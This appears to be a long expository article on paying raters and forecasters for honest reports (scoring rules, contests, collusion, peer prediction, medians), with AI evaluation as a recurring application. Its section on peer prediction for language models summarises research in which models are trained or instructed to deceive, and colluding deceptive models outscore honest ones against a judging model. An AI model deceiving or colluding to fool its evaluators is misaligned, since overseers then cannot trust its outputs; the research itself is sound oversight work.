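Real platforms don't always reward accuracy correctly. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than she believed. They also show that a forecaster who wants a good average Brier score should skip difficult questions. If her average penalty so far is 0.09, she should answer only questions with a probability below 10% or above 90%. A question with a 30% chance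 of "yes", for example, has an expected penalty of 0.21 even if she knows that probability exactly.

### When raters also care about the average

Weather forecasters who address the public tend to overstate small chances of rain, for example by reporting a 5% chance as 25%, because people dislike unexpected rain. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) cites this "wet bias" as evidence that experts do not always report what they believe. These forecasters care about their audience's reaction as well as accuracy.

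Suppose that a rater on a panel of n earns k times her Brier score and also gains b for each unit by which the average rises, where one unit is the whole scale from 0 to 1. If she reports e more than her belief, she loses ke² in expected score. The average rises by e/n, which is worth be/n to her. The difference between gain and loss is greatest when 2ke = b/n, so

overstatement = b / (2kn)

She overstates by the same amount whatever she believes and whatever the others report, unless her report reaches an end of the scale. The overstatement never falls to zero, however large k is.

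Suppose an employee of the developer gains $20 for every percentage point the average falls, so that b is −$2,000. With five raters and a perfect score worth $100, her best report under the formula is 200 points below her belief, so in practice she reports 0. To limit her understatement to five points, the overseer has to make a perfect score worth $4,000. Paying five raters could then cost up to $20,000, ten times what the employee would gain if the average fell from 100% to 0%. The overseer could save money by subtracting a fixed sum from every payment, but raters with poor scores would then owe the overseer money.

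Each rater's overstatement depends on the panel's size only through kn, the most the overseer could have to pay the whole panel, so dividing a fixed budget among more raters doesn't change the overstatement. The average is also off by b/(2kn) when all the raters have the same stake, but when they have opposite stakes, their distortions cancel at least partly.

A rater may instead want the average to match her own belief p, like the raters in the running example. Suppose she loses c times the squared distance between the average and p, and the other raters' reports have a mean of m. If she overstates by e, her total loss from both sources is

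ke² + c × [(n − 1)(p − m) − e]² / n²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

overstatement = c(n − 1)(p − m) / (kn² + c)

A rater overstates if she is above the others, understates if she is below them, and reports her belief if she agrees with them. With no payment for accuracy (k = 0), the fourth rater overstates by 15 points when her colleagues are honest, as before. She overstates by 0.6 points if k equals c, and by 7.5 if c is 25 times as large as k. The score has the same effect as the dislike of lying discussed earlier, with k/c in place of the penalty of 0.04, so the temptation to exaggerate again becomes small on large panels.

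If all the raters have this motive and know what the others will report, their exaggerations cancel. In equilibrium, each reports

p + (c / kn) × (p − the average belief)

The differences between the raters' beliefs and the average belief add up to zero, so the average report equals the average belief. With c at half of k, the five raters report 2.3, 7.8, 18.8, 35.3 and 95.8, and the average is still 32. This holds until a report reaches an end of the scale, as the fifth rater's does once c exceeds about 0.86k. A moderate payment for accuracy can thus keep the average report equal to the average belief without making the individual reports honest.

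### Paying raters to give up their stake

A bonus for accuracy weakens the influence of a rater's other motives but doesn't remove it. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) proposes to cancel that influence. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it.

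To put numbers on this, suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 50%, the kickback is $50, and a perfect Brier score is worth $100. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 40% can report just over 50%. This costs her about $1 in expected score and earns her $50. Under Boutilier's compensation rule, the mayor pays

payment = proper score − the forecaster's benefit from the decision

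The mayor deducts $50 from the forecaster's payment whenever the mayor rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster has only her score to maximize. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty optimal for such an expert only if it has this form. For a rater who gains b per unit of the average, the equivalent deduction is b times the average.

To use the rule, the overseer must know how much each possible decision is worth to the rater under each possible outcome. The rater is the obvious person to ask, but has a reason to misstate these values. The rater does not need to know how the overseer makes decisions. The overseer only has to announce the score and promise to deduct whatever the rater gains from her decision.

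A rough estimate of the rater's stake still helps. If the overseer can narrow each of these values to a range of width δ, the rater can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. With a Brier score worth k, a misreport of e costs her ke², so she will misreport by at most √(2δ/k). With a range of $50 and a perfect score worth $10,000, this limit is ten percentage points. A misreport does harm only if it changes the decision, and a small one can do so only near the point where the overseer is almost indifferent between the options, so it does little harm. Boutilier therefore suggests making the penalties for misreporting steepest around the points where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

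The rule can be expensive, because a forecaster who expects a large deduction may refuse to take part and hope that the mayor rents the hall anyway. To ensure that she takes part, the mayor has to offer her at least as much as she would get from her favourite decision. Boutilier concludes that overseers who can't require an expert to give a forecast should look for experts whose interests match their own or whose stake is small.

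In an ordinary prediction market based on scoring rules, each expert pays the previous one for the right to revise the forecast, so the organiser in effect pays for only one forecast. But when the experts have a stake in the decision, Boutilier sees no way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of experts, even if they all want the same thing.

### Why contests push forecasters to extremes

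Many organisers give a prize to the forecaster with the best score instead of paying everyone. This changes the incentives even if the scoring rule is proper. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival, and found that they typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1.

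*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

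Some contestants do choose their entries strategically. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He explained afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Honesty isn't always the best way to win a contest that covers many events, despite the common argument that it wins in the long run because luck matters less. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which one forecaster knows which way each of many coins is biased, while her rivals know nothing and report 50%. Suppose each coin has a 90% chance of landing on its favoured side. If the informed forecaster reports 90%, she beats her rivals only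 if more than 70% of the coins land as she expects. If she reports 70%, more than 60% is enough. Reporting 70% lowers her expected score but makes her less likely to lose.

Hedging barely raises her chance of winning. With 32 coins, she wins about 99.92% of the time if she is honest and almost always if she hedges. But she has no reason to be honest either, and an overseer who averages the reports would receive 70% from the only person who knows that the answer is 90%. However, Monroe and colleagues prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they have a chance of winning and are sufficiently unsure of each other's reports and of the outcomes.

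*WOMAC* (2025) finds that honest reporting is also an equilibrium for a wide range of beliefs if the organiser can score forecasts against the true value rather than a noisy outcome. With a forecast of the chance of rain, though, the organiser sees only whether it rained, which is a very noisy sign of whether 80% was a good forecast.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. A rater can choose among infinitely many reports, but her report can affect who wins in only finitely many ways, so some misreports must serve her as well as the truth.

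Their solution is to let chance decide. For a single event, each forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The idea of comparing each forecaster with the average of the others comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's payment rule in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, and her chance of winning rises linearly with her own score. She therefore wants the highest expected score, which she gets by reporting honestly if the scoring rule is proper. In the example above, the first forecaster thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80%, and 49.9% if she reports 91%.

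The lottery's drawback is that accuracy barely affects who wins. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so on a panel of 100 even a perfect forecaster with hopeless rivals wins at most 2% of the time. With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize, provided the events are independent. Honesty remains the best strategy if forecasters also believe that nothing about one event, including the others' reports on it, is informative about another.

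### Are honest forecasts always better for the average?

An overseer who only wants an accurate average may not need to stop contestants from exaggerating. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), Lichtendahl and colleagues studied contests in which each forecaster has both public and private information. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the paper found that the plain average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. Contestants who move away from the consensus to stand out give public information less weight, which reduces the shared information bias described earlier.

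This supports contests only if the overseer insists on a plain average. Witkowski and colleagues point out that more sophisticated methods, such as extremizing, consistently outperform plain averaging in practice and can use honest reports.

Contests also discourage people from sharing evidence. Sempere and Lawsen describe a $50,000 tournament on AI progress, held on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose organisers began requiring each participant to publish at least three comments. One of the site's ten best forecasters reported commenting less over time because "it's better for me not to share." For an overseer, losing the reasons may be worse than receiving some exaggerated numbers, since reasons show which evidence the raters have in common.

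### When raters make a deal

Two raters who are paid by Brier score can also increase their combined pay by agreeing on what to report. For example, if one believes an event has a probability of 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.8, they earn more in total by both reporting 0.6 than by reporting their own beliefs.

| | Total score if the event happens | Total score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of 0.4 and 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
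| Reports of 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.68 | 1.28 |

They gain 0.08 whatever the outcome. A group's total penalty is the sum of the squared distances between the reports and their mean, plus n times the squared distance between that mean and the outcome. If everyone reports the mean, the first part becomes zero and the second stays the same. The five raters in the running example would together gain 0.473 by all reporting 32, or $47.30 if a perfect score is worth $100.

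The deal works only if the two raters pool their pay and split it, because each expects her own score to fall by 0.04 when she reports 0.6. An overseer can make this harder by keeping raters anonymous to each other. But Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, note that organisers often put forecasters in small groups to discuss their estimates, which gives them an opportunity to collude. A middleman could also collect honest estimates, submit their average under everyone's name and keep the profit.

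In the example, the average is 0.6 either way, but the overseer can no longer see that the raters disagreed, so she may be too confident in the result and fail to ask for more opinions. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, add that she can't give more weight to the raters she trusts or find out who is accurate. The median may also change. In the running example, it would rise from 20 to 32.

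Paying for accuracy does not always protect the average either. The two raters are sure to earn more than they would by reporting honestly if they both submit the same number, anywhere between about 0.553 and 0.632, so they could move the average several points in a direction they like.

In 2011 Chun and Shachter showed that every strictly proper scoring rule leaves room for collusion when it is applied to each rater separately. They thought it unlikely that any payment scheme could both make honesty strictly best and rule out collusion. Freeman and colleagues found one that does both if nobody may report a probability too close to 0 or 1, but it is impractical. With five raters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, payments could reach about 10 trillion dollars. Dividing every payment by a huge number would make them affordable, but raters whose reports average close to 50% would then earn almost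 nothing, whatever they reported.

Some simpler schemes have weaker guarantees. For example, an overseer can pay a dollar to each rater whose report was on the correct side of 50%. Raters then gain nothing by colluding, but a rater who believes 60% has no reason to report 60% rather than 99%. To give raters a reason to be exact, the overseer can also pay everyone based on the score of the median report. An honest report is then never worse than any other and is sometimes better, although a rater who is sure she won't affect the median can still misreport without losing money.

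Neyman and Roughgarden solved the original problem. For an event that either happens or doesn't, their scheme amounts to paying each of n raters

own score − (n − 1)² × (score of the others' average report) + α × q

Here q is the average probability that the others gave to what happened, and α is a constant that must be either negative or at least 2(n − 1)². Honesty remains strictly best because a rater's own report affects only the first term. The first two terms together make a colluding group's total pay depend only on the average of its reports, so its members gain nothing by hiding their disagreement. Because of the third term, they lose money under at least one outcome if they move that average.

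A drawback of the scheme's formula is that, with five raters, colleagues' reports can change a rater's pay by at least 16 times as much as her own report can. If α is negative, she also earns more when her colleagues are wrong, which gives her a reason to mislead them. With the larger values of α, she earns more when they are right, so those values are better for an overseer who wants raters to share evidence.

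### When accuracy earns influence

Some overseers reward accuracy with influence instead of money. The election forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, for example, gave more weight in its averages to polling firms that had been accurate in the past. A standard method multiplies an expert's weight after each event by 1 − η × loss, where the loss measures her error and η, between 0 and 1/2, sets how fast weights change.

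Roughgarden and Schrijvers ask what an expert will report if she wants the highest possible weight. With a squared loss, her expected weight rises and falls with her expected Brier score, so she reports honestly. With a loss equal to the plain distance, she reports 0% or 100%, for the reason given above. If one expert thinks the event has a 49% chance and another is certain it will happen, they report 0% and 100%. Their beliefs clearly favour the event, but the overseer sees an even split. This matters in practice because FiveThirtyEight's ratings at the time relied mainly on plain distances.

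Influence is relative, however, so an expert is more likely to care about her share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that the standard method then fails to make honesty her best strategy, even with a squared loss. In its example, one expert believes 50% and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so a good score gains her a larger share than an equally good score would if the event didn't happen. She therefore does better by reporting above 50%. With five experts of equal weight and η at 1/2, her best report is about 58%, although it raises her expected share by less than a tenth of a percentage point compared with an honest report.

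Their remedy is to compare each expert with the group:

new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)]

The weights now always add up to 1 without rescaling, and an expert's new weight falls linearly as her own loss rises. With a squared loss, or any other proper loss, she again does best by reporting honestly. The rule also works when the overseer uses the weighted average of the reports. In a test on forecasts of American football games, the rule predicted about as well as the standard method. Both methods received the same reports, so the test did not measure what the overseer would gain from more honest experts. A third method, which does not guarantee honesty, predicted better than either.

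This guarantee covers only experts who look one event ahead. An expert who also cares about her weight after later events can sometimes gain by misreporting today, though the gain was negligible in the examples that Freeman and colleagues found. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents a method that makes honesty strictly best for experts who care about any future events. Over time, the method performs nearly as well per event as the best single expert.

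One method adapts the lottery for forecasting contests. Before each new event, it picks an expert at random for each past event and gives her a penalty point with a probability between 50% and 75%, depending on how inaccurate she was. The expert with the fewest points supplies the next forecast. The method redraws all the points each time, so experts can't adjust their reports to a known score. An expert can only make future penalties less likely, which she does by reporting honestly.

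The method learns slowly because each past event provides information about only one randomly chosen expert. The guaranteed limit on its shortfall relative to the best expert grows with the square root of the number of experts. If the experts were honest anyway, the limit could grow with only the square root of the logarithm of that number. For 100 experts, these factors are 10 and about 2.1. The proof also assumes that experts treat events as unrelated and so learn nothing about later events from earlier outcomes. Forecasts of AI progress would often violate this assumption, since a surprising result this month changes what experts expect next month.

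All these methods assume that experts want influence for its own sake. A rater who wants a high or low average can report honestly until she has built up weight, then exaggerate when the stakes are high. If she has a share w of the total weight and gains b for each unit the average rises, she overstates by bw/(2k), which raises the average by bw²/(2k). If her record of accuracy doubles w, she shifts the average four times as far.

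## Can raters be paid for honesty when no answer key exists?

Many judgments of AI systems can never be scored against an outcome. No event reveals how helpful a chatbot's answer was, and a forecast about the 2040s will be settled too late to affect anyone's pay today. In these cases, the overseer can only compare raters' reports with each other. Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes that do this while trying not to reward raters for following the crowd.

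### Why rewarding agreement produces conformity

The obvious scheme is to pay a rater more the closer her report is to the average of the others' reports. In the Gaussian example, where the prior mean is 0, a rater who sees signal s expects both the truth and a colleague's signal to be s/2.

If her colleagues honestly report their beliefs, which are half their signals, she expects their reports to average s/4. She therefore reports s/4 instead of her own belief, s/2. If they reason the same way, she expects s/8 and reports that. In general, if everyone reports a times her signal, a rater expects the others' average to be a × s/2, so a must equal a/2. The only solution is a = 0, which means that everyone reports the prior mean, whatever she has seen. (The raters could also settle on some other fixed number, which would be equally uninformative.)

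If the fourth rater were paid for agreement, she would conform instead of exaggerating. Her belief is 35 and the public information is at 20, so she would report 27.5, then 23.75 once she realised that her colleagues were doing the same, and eventually 20.

*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) shows that paying raters for agreement elicits only what they know they have in common. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if the site pays her for agreeing with that buyer, she will not report the problem. A rater who finds a rare failure in an AI system that usually behaves well has the same incentive not to report it.

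### Scoring the forecast that a report implies

Miller and colleagues solved this problem by treating each rater's report as evidence about what a colleague will report. After a rater reports her signal, the overseer uses it to calculate the probability of each report a colleague could give. The overseer then scores this forecast with a proper scoring rule, using the colleague's actual report in place of the missing answer key.

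In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A rater has a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. After a bad experience, she thinks a colleague is 54% likely to have had a good one, so a rater paid for agreement would report a good experience. Peer prediction instead treats a report of a bad experience as a 54% forecast that the colleague had a good one, and a report of a good experience as a 71% forecast. Since she believes the chance is 54%, she expects a higher logarithmic score if she is honest (−0.69) than if she lies (−0.75).

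The same idea fixes the scheme in the Gaussian example. The overseer asks raters for their signals instead of their beliefs, halves each rater's report, and penalises the squared distance between the halved report and a colleague's report. A rater with signal s who trusts her colleague to be honest expects the colleague to report s/2, so her best report is s.

Honesty is a Nash equilibrium of this scheme, but the overseer has to know the prior and how the raters' signals are related, and the raters have to agree with her about both. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior and this relationship from past ratings. A rater who knows something that the overseer's calculation leaves out may still misreport. For example, an economist on a mixed panel may guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal and shade her own rating towards their view.

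Peer prediction also fails if a rater's signal tells her nothing about the report used to score her. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, describes an AI-assisted attempt to design a peer-prediction scheme for honest grades. The scheme scored each grader's report against a quantity constructed to be independent of what she had seen, so a constant report would have scored at least as well as an honest one. The AI system's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

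### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004) proposed in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, does not require the overseer to know the prior. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. Her answer then earns

score = log (actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of all the raters' predictions. A second part of the payment rewards her for predicting the shares accurately.

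Suppose a large crowd rates a bad product from the previous example, and 55% of the raters have a bad experience. Those raters expect 46% of the others to have had one, while the rest of the crowd expects 29%, so the predicted share is about 37.5%. Bad experiences are more common than predicted, so reporting one earns 0.38, whereas reporting a good experience earns −0.30. If the product is good, reporting a bad experience earns −0.73 and reporting a good one earns 0.22.

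A rater who has had a bad experience thinks the product is 79% likely to be bad. She therefore expects to earn about 0.15 by reporting honestly and −0.19 by lying. Her experience makes her think bad experiences are more common than other people realise, so she expects her answer to be surprisingly common even if it is a minority view.

*Bayesian Truth Serum*, a page from Prelec's university, MIT, lists artistic judgments, medical diagnoses and political forecasts among the method's applications. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that the method's guarantee requires very many raters per question. A later version works for small groups, but pays the most when everyone blindly gives the same answer. Asking for predictions also burdens raters, and many people are bad at estimating probabilities.

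### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Blind agreement can also pay well in the original peer-prediction scheme. If everyone in the example always reports a good experience, each rater scores log 0.71, or −0.34, which is higher than the honest raters' average of −0.63. Nobody gains by being the only honest rater, so this is a Nash equilibrium too, even though the reports contain no information and nobody has to try the product.

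Dasgupta and Ghosh prevent this by using several tasks. For questions with two possible answers, their scheme rewards two raters for agreeing on the same task, then subtracts how often they would agree on different tasks:

payment = agreement on the same task − agreement on different tasks

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give an example that carries over to raters who flag harmful answers from a chatbot. One rater judges answers A and B, and another judges B, C and D. Both flag B, so each earns 1. The overseer then subtracts the share of the second rater's judgments of C and D that match the first rater's judgment of A. The first rater did not flag A, and the second flagged D but not C, so the share is 0.5 and each rater receives 0.5. If both had flagged everything, each would have received 1 − 1 = 0.

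Shnayder and colleagues also give the probabilities for a typical pair of raters. In the chatbot example, both raters see a problem in 40% of answers, neither sees one in 30%, and they disagree about the other 30%, so each rater sees a problem in 55%. The table shows the expected payment for several strategies.

| Strategy | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement on different answers | Payment |
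|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
| Both flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other flags everything | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Both flag the longer half of the answers | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Raters no longer gain by flagging everything, whether one of them does it or both do. But the last row shows that raters can earn more than twice as much as honest raters if they share a cue unrelated to harm, such as an answer's length.

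### From yes-or-no questions to rating scales

Many overseers average scores from 1 to 5, a scale on which the basic scheme encourages raters to merge neighbouring grades. A rater who thinks an answer deserves a 1 will often have a colleague who gives it a 2. If both agree to report 1 whenever they think 1 or 2, they match more often than chance would predict and earn more. The average of their scores then no longer distinguishes between the two grades.

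Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this problem is using 325,523 grades that students on a large online course platform gave each other's work on 104 questions. The basic scheme was safe from merging on about a third of the questions with three possible grades and on none of those with four or five.

The correlated agreement mechanism counts two different grades as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Raters then can't earn more than they would by being honest, and those who ignore the work earn nothing. On about half of the 104 questions, however, some grades had the same pattern of matches, so a rater could still report them as a single grade without losing money.

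To use this mechanism, the overseer must know which grades tend to occur together, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains. She can estimate this from the reports if the raters complete enough tasks. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), few schemes have good incentives without assumptions about how raters' signals are related. It describes payments based on mutual information as a promising alternative. Mutual information measures how much one rater's reports reveal about another's.

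Most schemes also assume that raters want the highest expected payment. A contractor who loses her job if her score falls below a threshold may care more about her chance of staying above it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) finds that no existing scheme guarantees honesty for such raters without strong assumptions, and presents one that does for questions with two possible answers. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) presents a scheme for rankings, which developers also use in RLHF. It pays a rater according to how many pairs of items she puts in the same order as a randomly chosen colleague does. If her colleagues are honest, an honest ranking gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as a false one, under common models of how people rank things.

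### Can raters coordinate?

Multi-task schemes can work with as few as two raters and three tasks, but the tasks must be similar, and raters must not know which ones they share. Raters also must not coordinate. To discourage this, Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until all the reports are in, then choosing at random which raters to compare. The overseer can also fund each rater's payment from another rater's, so that the group cannot profit from a deal.

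Neither measure stops raters from relying on the same irrelevant cue, which they can do without any agreement between them. Two AI judges built on the same model may both dislike long answers, and peer prediction would reward them for sharing that bias. One proposed remedy is to check a random sample of reports against a trusted judgment. Dasgupta and Ghosh think checking enough reports would waste a lot of effort. But they show that in their scheme, careful and honest work is essentially the only equilibrium if every task has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater who is honest and right more than half the time.

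Experimental results are mixed on whether people find the uninformative equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues cite one 2014 experiment with strong evidence that they do, and another from the same year in which such equilibria did not seem to be a problem. Participants in the second experiment had many possible answers to choose from, which made it harder to settle on one. A review by Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple, intuitive schemes may be easier to test and apply.

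### What if a rater cares about the average?

Peer prediction also assumes that raters care only about their pay, which may not hold when reports are averaged. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude, for example, a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. The raters in the running example also violate this assumption, because they want the average to match their targets.

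Suppose a rater wants a chatbot to look dangerous. She gains b dollars if the share of raters who flag an answer rises from 0 to 100%, and proportionally less for a smaller rise, so on a panel of n raters her own flag is worth b/n dollars to her. The overseer pays k dollars for each unit in the table above.

If she sees no problem in an answer, an honest colleague agrees with her 67% of the time, compared with 45% by chance. Reporting honestly therefore earns her about 0.22k. If she flags the answer anyway, her colleague agrees 33% of the time, compared with 55% by chance, so she loses 0.22k. A false flag costs her about 0.43k in total, and she is honest only if

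b < 0.43 × k × n

With five raters and k at $1, the limit is about $2.17, so a rater who stands to gain $2 reports honestly and one who stands to gain $3 flags everything. Under the Brier score, by contrast, even a small stake leads a rater to overstate slightly.

Miller and colleagues propose making the payments large enough to outweigh any conflict of interest up to a size the overseer chooses. They note that large payments may also make raters put more effort into each judgment than it is worth. The bigger problem is that the payments protect the overseer only while the other raters are honest. If all five raters have the same stake and flag everything, each loses an average of 0.195k in payments per answer, while the share of flags rises from 55% to 100%. They gain once b exceeds 0.43k, a fifth of the limit for a lone rater. Once the other raters flag everything, a rater's payment is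 zero whatever she reports and however large k is, so even the smallest stake is enough to keep her flagging everything too.

Numerical estimates have a similar problem. In the Gaussian example, suppose the overseer averages the beliefs that the reports imply. If only one rater has a stake, she overstates her belief by b/(2kn), as she would if the overseer scored her against a known outcome. But if her colleagues overstate their signals by five points, she expects their reports to be five points higher. The overseer halves her report before comparing it with theirs, so she has to add ten points to match that increase. If they expect this and also add ten, she has to add 20. The overseer never checks the reports against the truth when setting payments, so a shared bias can grow until the reports reach the end of the scale.

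### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models whose answers are too difficult for the available judges to check. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer (the target) is, both before and after reading another participant's answer (the source). The source earns

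score = log P(target, given source) − log P(target)

If the source's answer doubles the probability of the target's answer, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. All participants take turns as source and target. The prompt includes three earlier questions with both participants' answers to show the expert how each participant tends to answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in which every participant earns at least as much as in any other. The average score of honest participants is the mutual information between their answers, and a participant cannot increase it by distorting what it knows. The proof assumes all the models share a prior. A second theorem relaxes this assumption and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the pools of participants and experts are large and diverse enough.

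The training experiment used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. The researchers first damaged a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of the original model then served as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. The researchers then trained the damaged model to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. It regained most of its lost accuracy, although the training never used the correct answers. Training on grades from an AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

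Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Peer prediction worked better when the expert was much weaker than the participants, even when the participants were over 100 times its size. AI judges that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a lower score, while an expert that can solve the problem itself learns little from the source.

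A strong expert can therefore be a disadvantage. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
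| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no result. But they suggest that an overseer with a capable and trustworthy judge should simply ask it for a grade.

To test whether peer prediction rewards answers just for resembling the majority, the researchers used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and participants from different model families. Weak experts still did better. They also did better when the deceptive participant was a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF, without instructions to deceive.

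The method is less reliable in some subjects and for single answers. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but not in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56). When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same question, the honest copy scored higher 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the models.

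The theorems also do not cover collusion. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up at least half the group. A 360-million-parameter expert was more resistant to deception, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

None of these experiments gave a model a stake in the panel's average. The deceptive models followed instructions or habits from earlier training rather than choosing scores to bring about a particular result. The models also dated from 2024 or earlier, so the experiments do not show whether today's much more capable models would find a shared cue that earns a higher reward than honesty.

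## Do medians and trimmed means remove the incentive?

Scoring rules and peer prediction keep the average and pay raters to report honestly. An overseer who has no budget for this, or no outcome to score against, can instead change how she combines the reports. Raters who each want a particular result can't gain by misreporting if she takes the median, but they usually can if she takes a trimmed mean.

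### Why misreporting to a median doesn't pay

The median is strategyproof when there is an odd number of raters and each prefers results closer to her target. This means that no rater can do better than reporting her target, whatever the others report. If she reports her target and the median is above it, any other report up to the median would leave the median unchanged, because her report would not have crossed it. A report above the median could only raise it, which would take it further from her target. The same argument in reverse covers a rater whose target is above the median, and a rater whose target equals the median already has the result she wants.

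In the running example, the raters want results of 5, 10, 20, 35 and 90, and the median is 20. The fourth rater would like 35, but if she reports 100 the median is still 20. She can move it only by reporting less than 20, which takes it further from 35.

Cohensius, Manor and colleagues (2016) point out in *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* that groups can't gain either. A group can raise the median only if at least one member whose target is at or below the median reports a number above it, and that member ends up worse off. She might still agree if the others paid her.

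With an even number of raters, organisers commonly average the two middle reports, which restores the incentive to exaggerate. If four raters want 5, 20, 35 and 90 and report honestly, the result is 27.5, but the third can raise it to 35 by reporting 50. The overseer can prevent this by announcing in advance that she will use the lower (or the higher) of the two middle reports.

The proof requires single-peaked preferences, meaning a rater likes the result less the further it moves from her target in either direction. Without such a restriction, any strategyproof rule that can select any of three or more options must be a dictatorship, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The Stanford chapter *Aggregation* presents single-peaked preferences as one way around this result when developers combine people's preferences about AI.

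Some raters' preferences have more than one peak. An expert might want a risk figure of 80 because it would bring real safeguards, but prefer 0 to 40 because 40 would bring only paperwork. If two colleagues report 0 and two report 40, her honest report of 80 makes the median 40, whereas a report of 0 would make it 0, which she prefers.

The median also gives raters a reason to report the result they want, even if it differs from what they believe. If the fourth rater works for the developer and believes the correct value is 35 but wants the result to be 10, her best report is 10, which lowers the median from 20 to 10. Under the mean, she would report 0, which would lower the average from 32 to 25, a smaller change than the one she makes to the median.

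### Adding phantom reports

The median is one of a large family of strategyproof rules. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed how to construct them by adding fixed artificial reports, now known as phantoms, and taking the median of everything. With n raters and n − 1 phantoms α, the rule is

result = median(x₁, …, xₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁)

The overseer sets the phantoms before she sees any reports. They never change, so the proof for the ordinary median still works. The table shows how different phantoms change the result for the five reports in the running example.

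| Phantoms | What the rule selects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | The median report | 20 |
| 0, 100, 100, 100 | The second-highest report | 35 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | The highest report | 90 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, unless all raters are on the same side of it | 50 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | A report or a phantom, depending on the panel | 35 |

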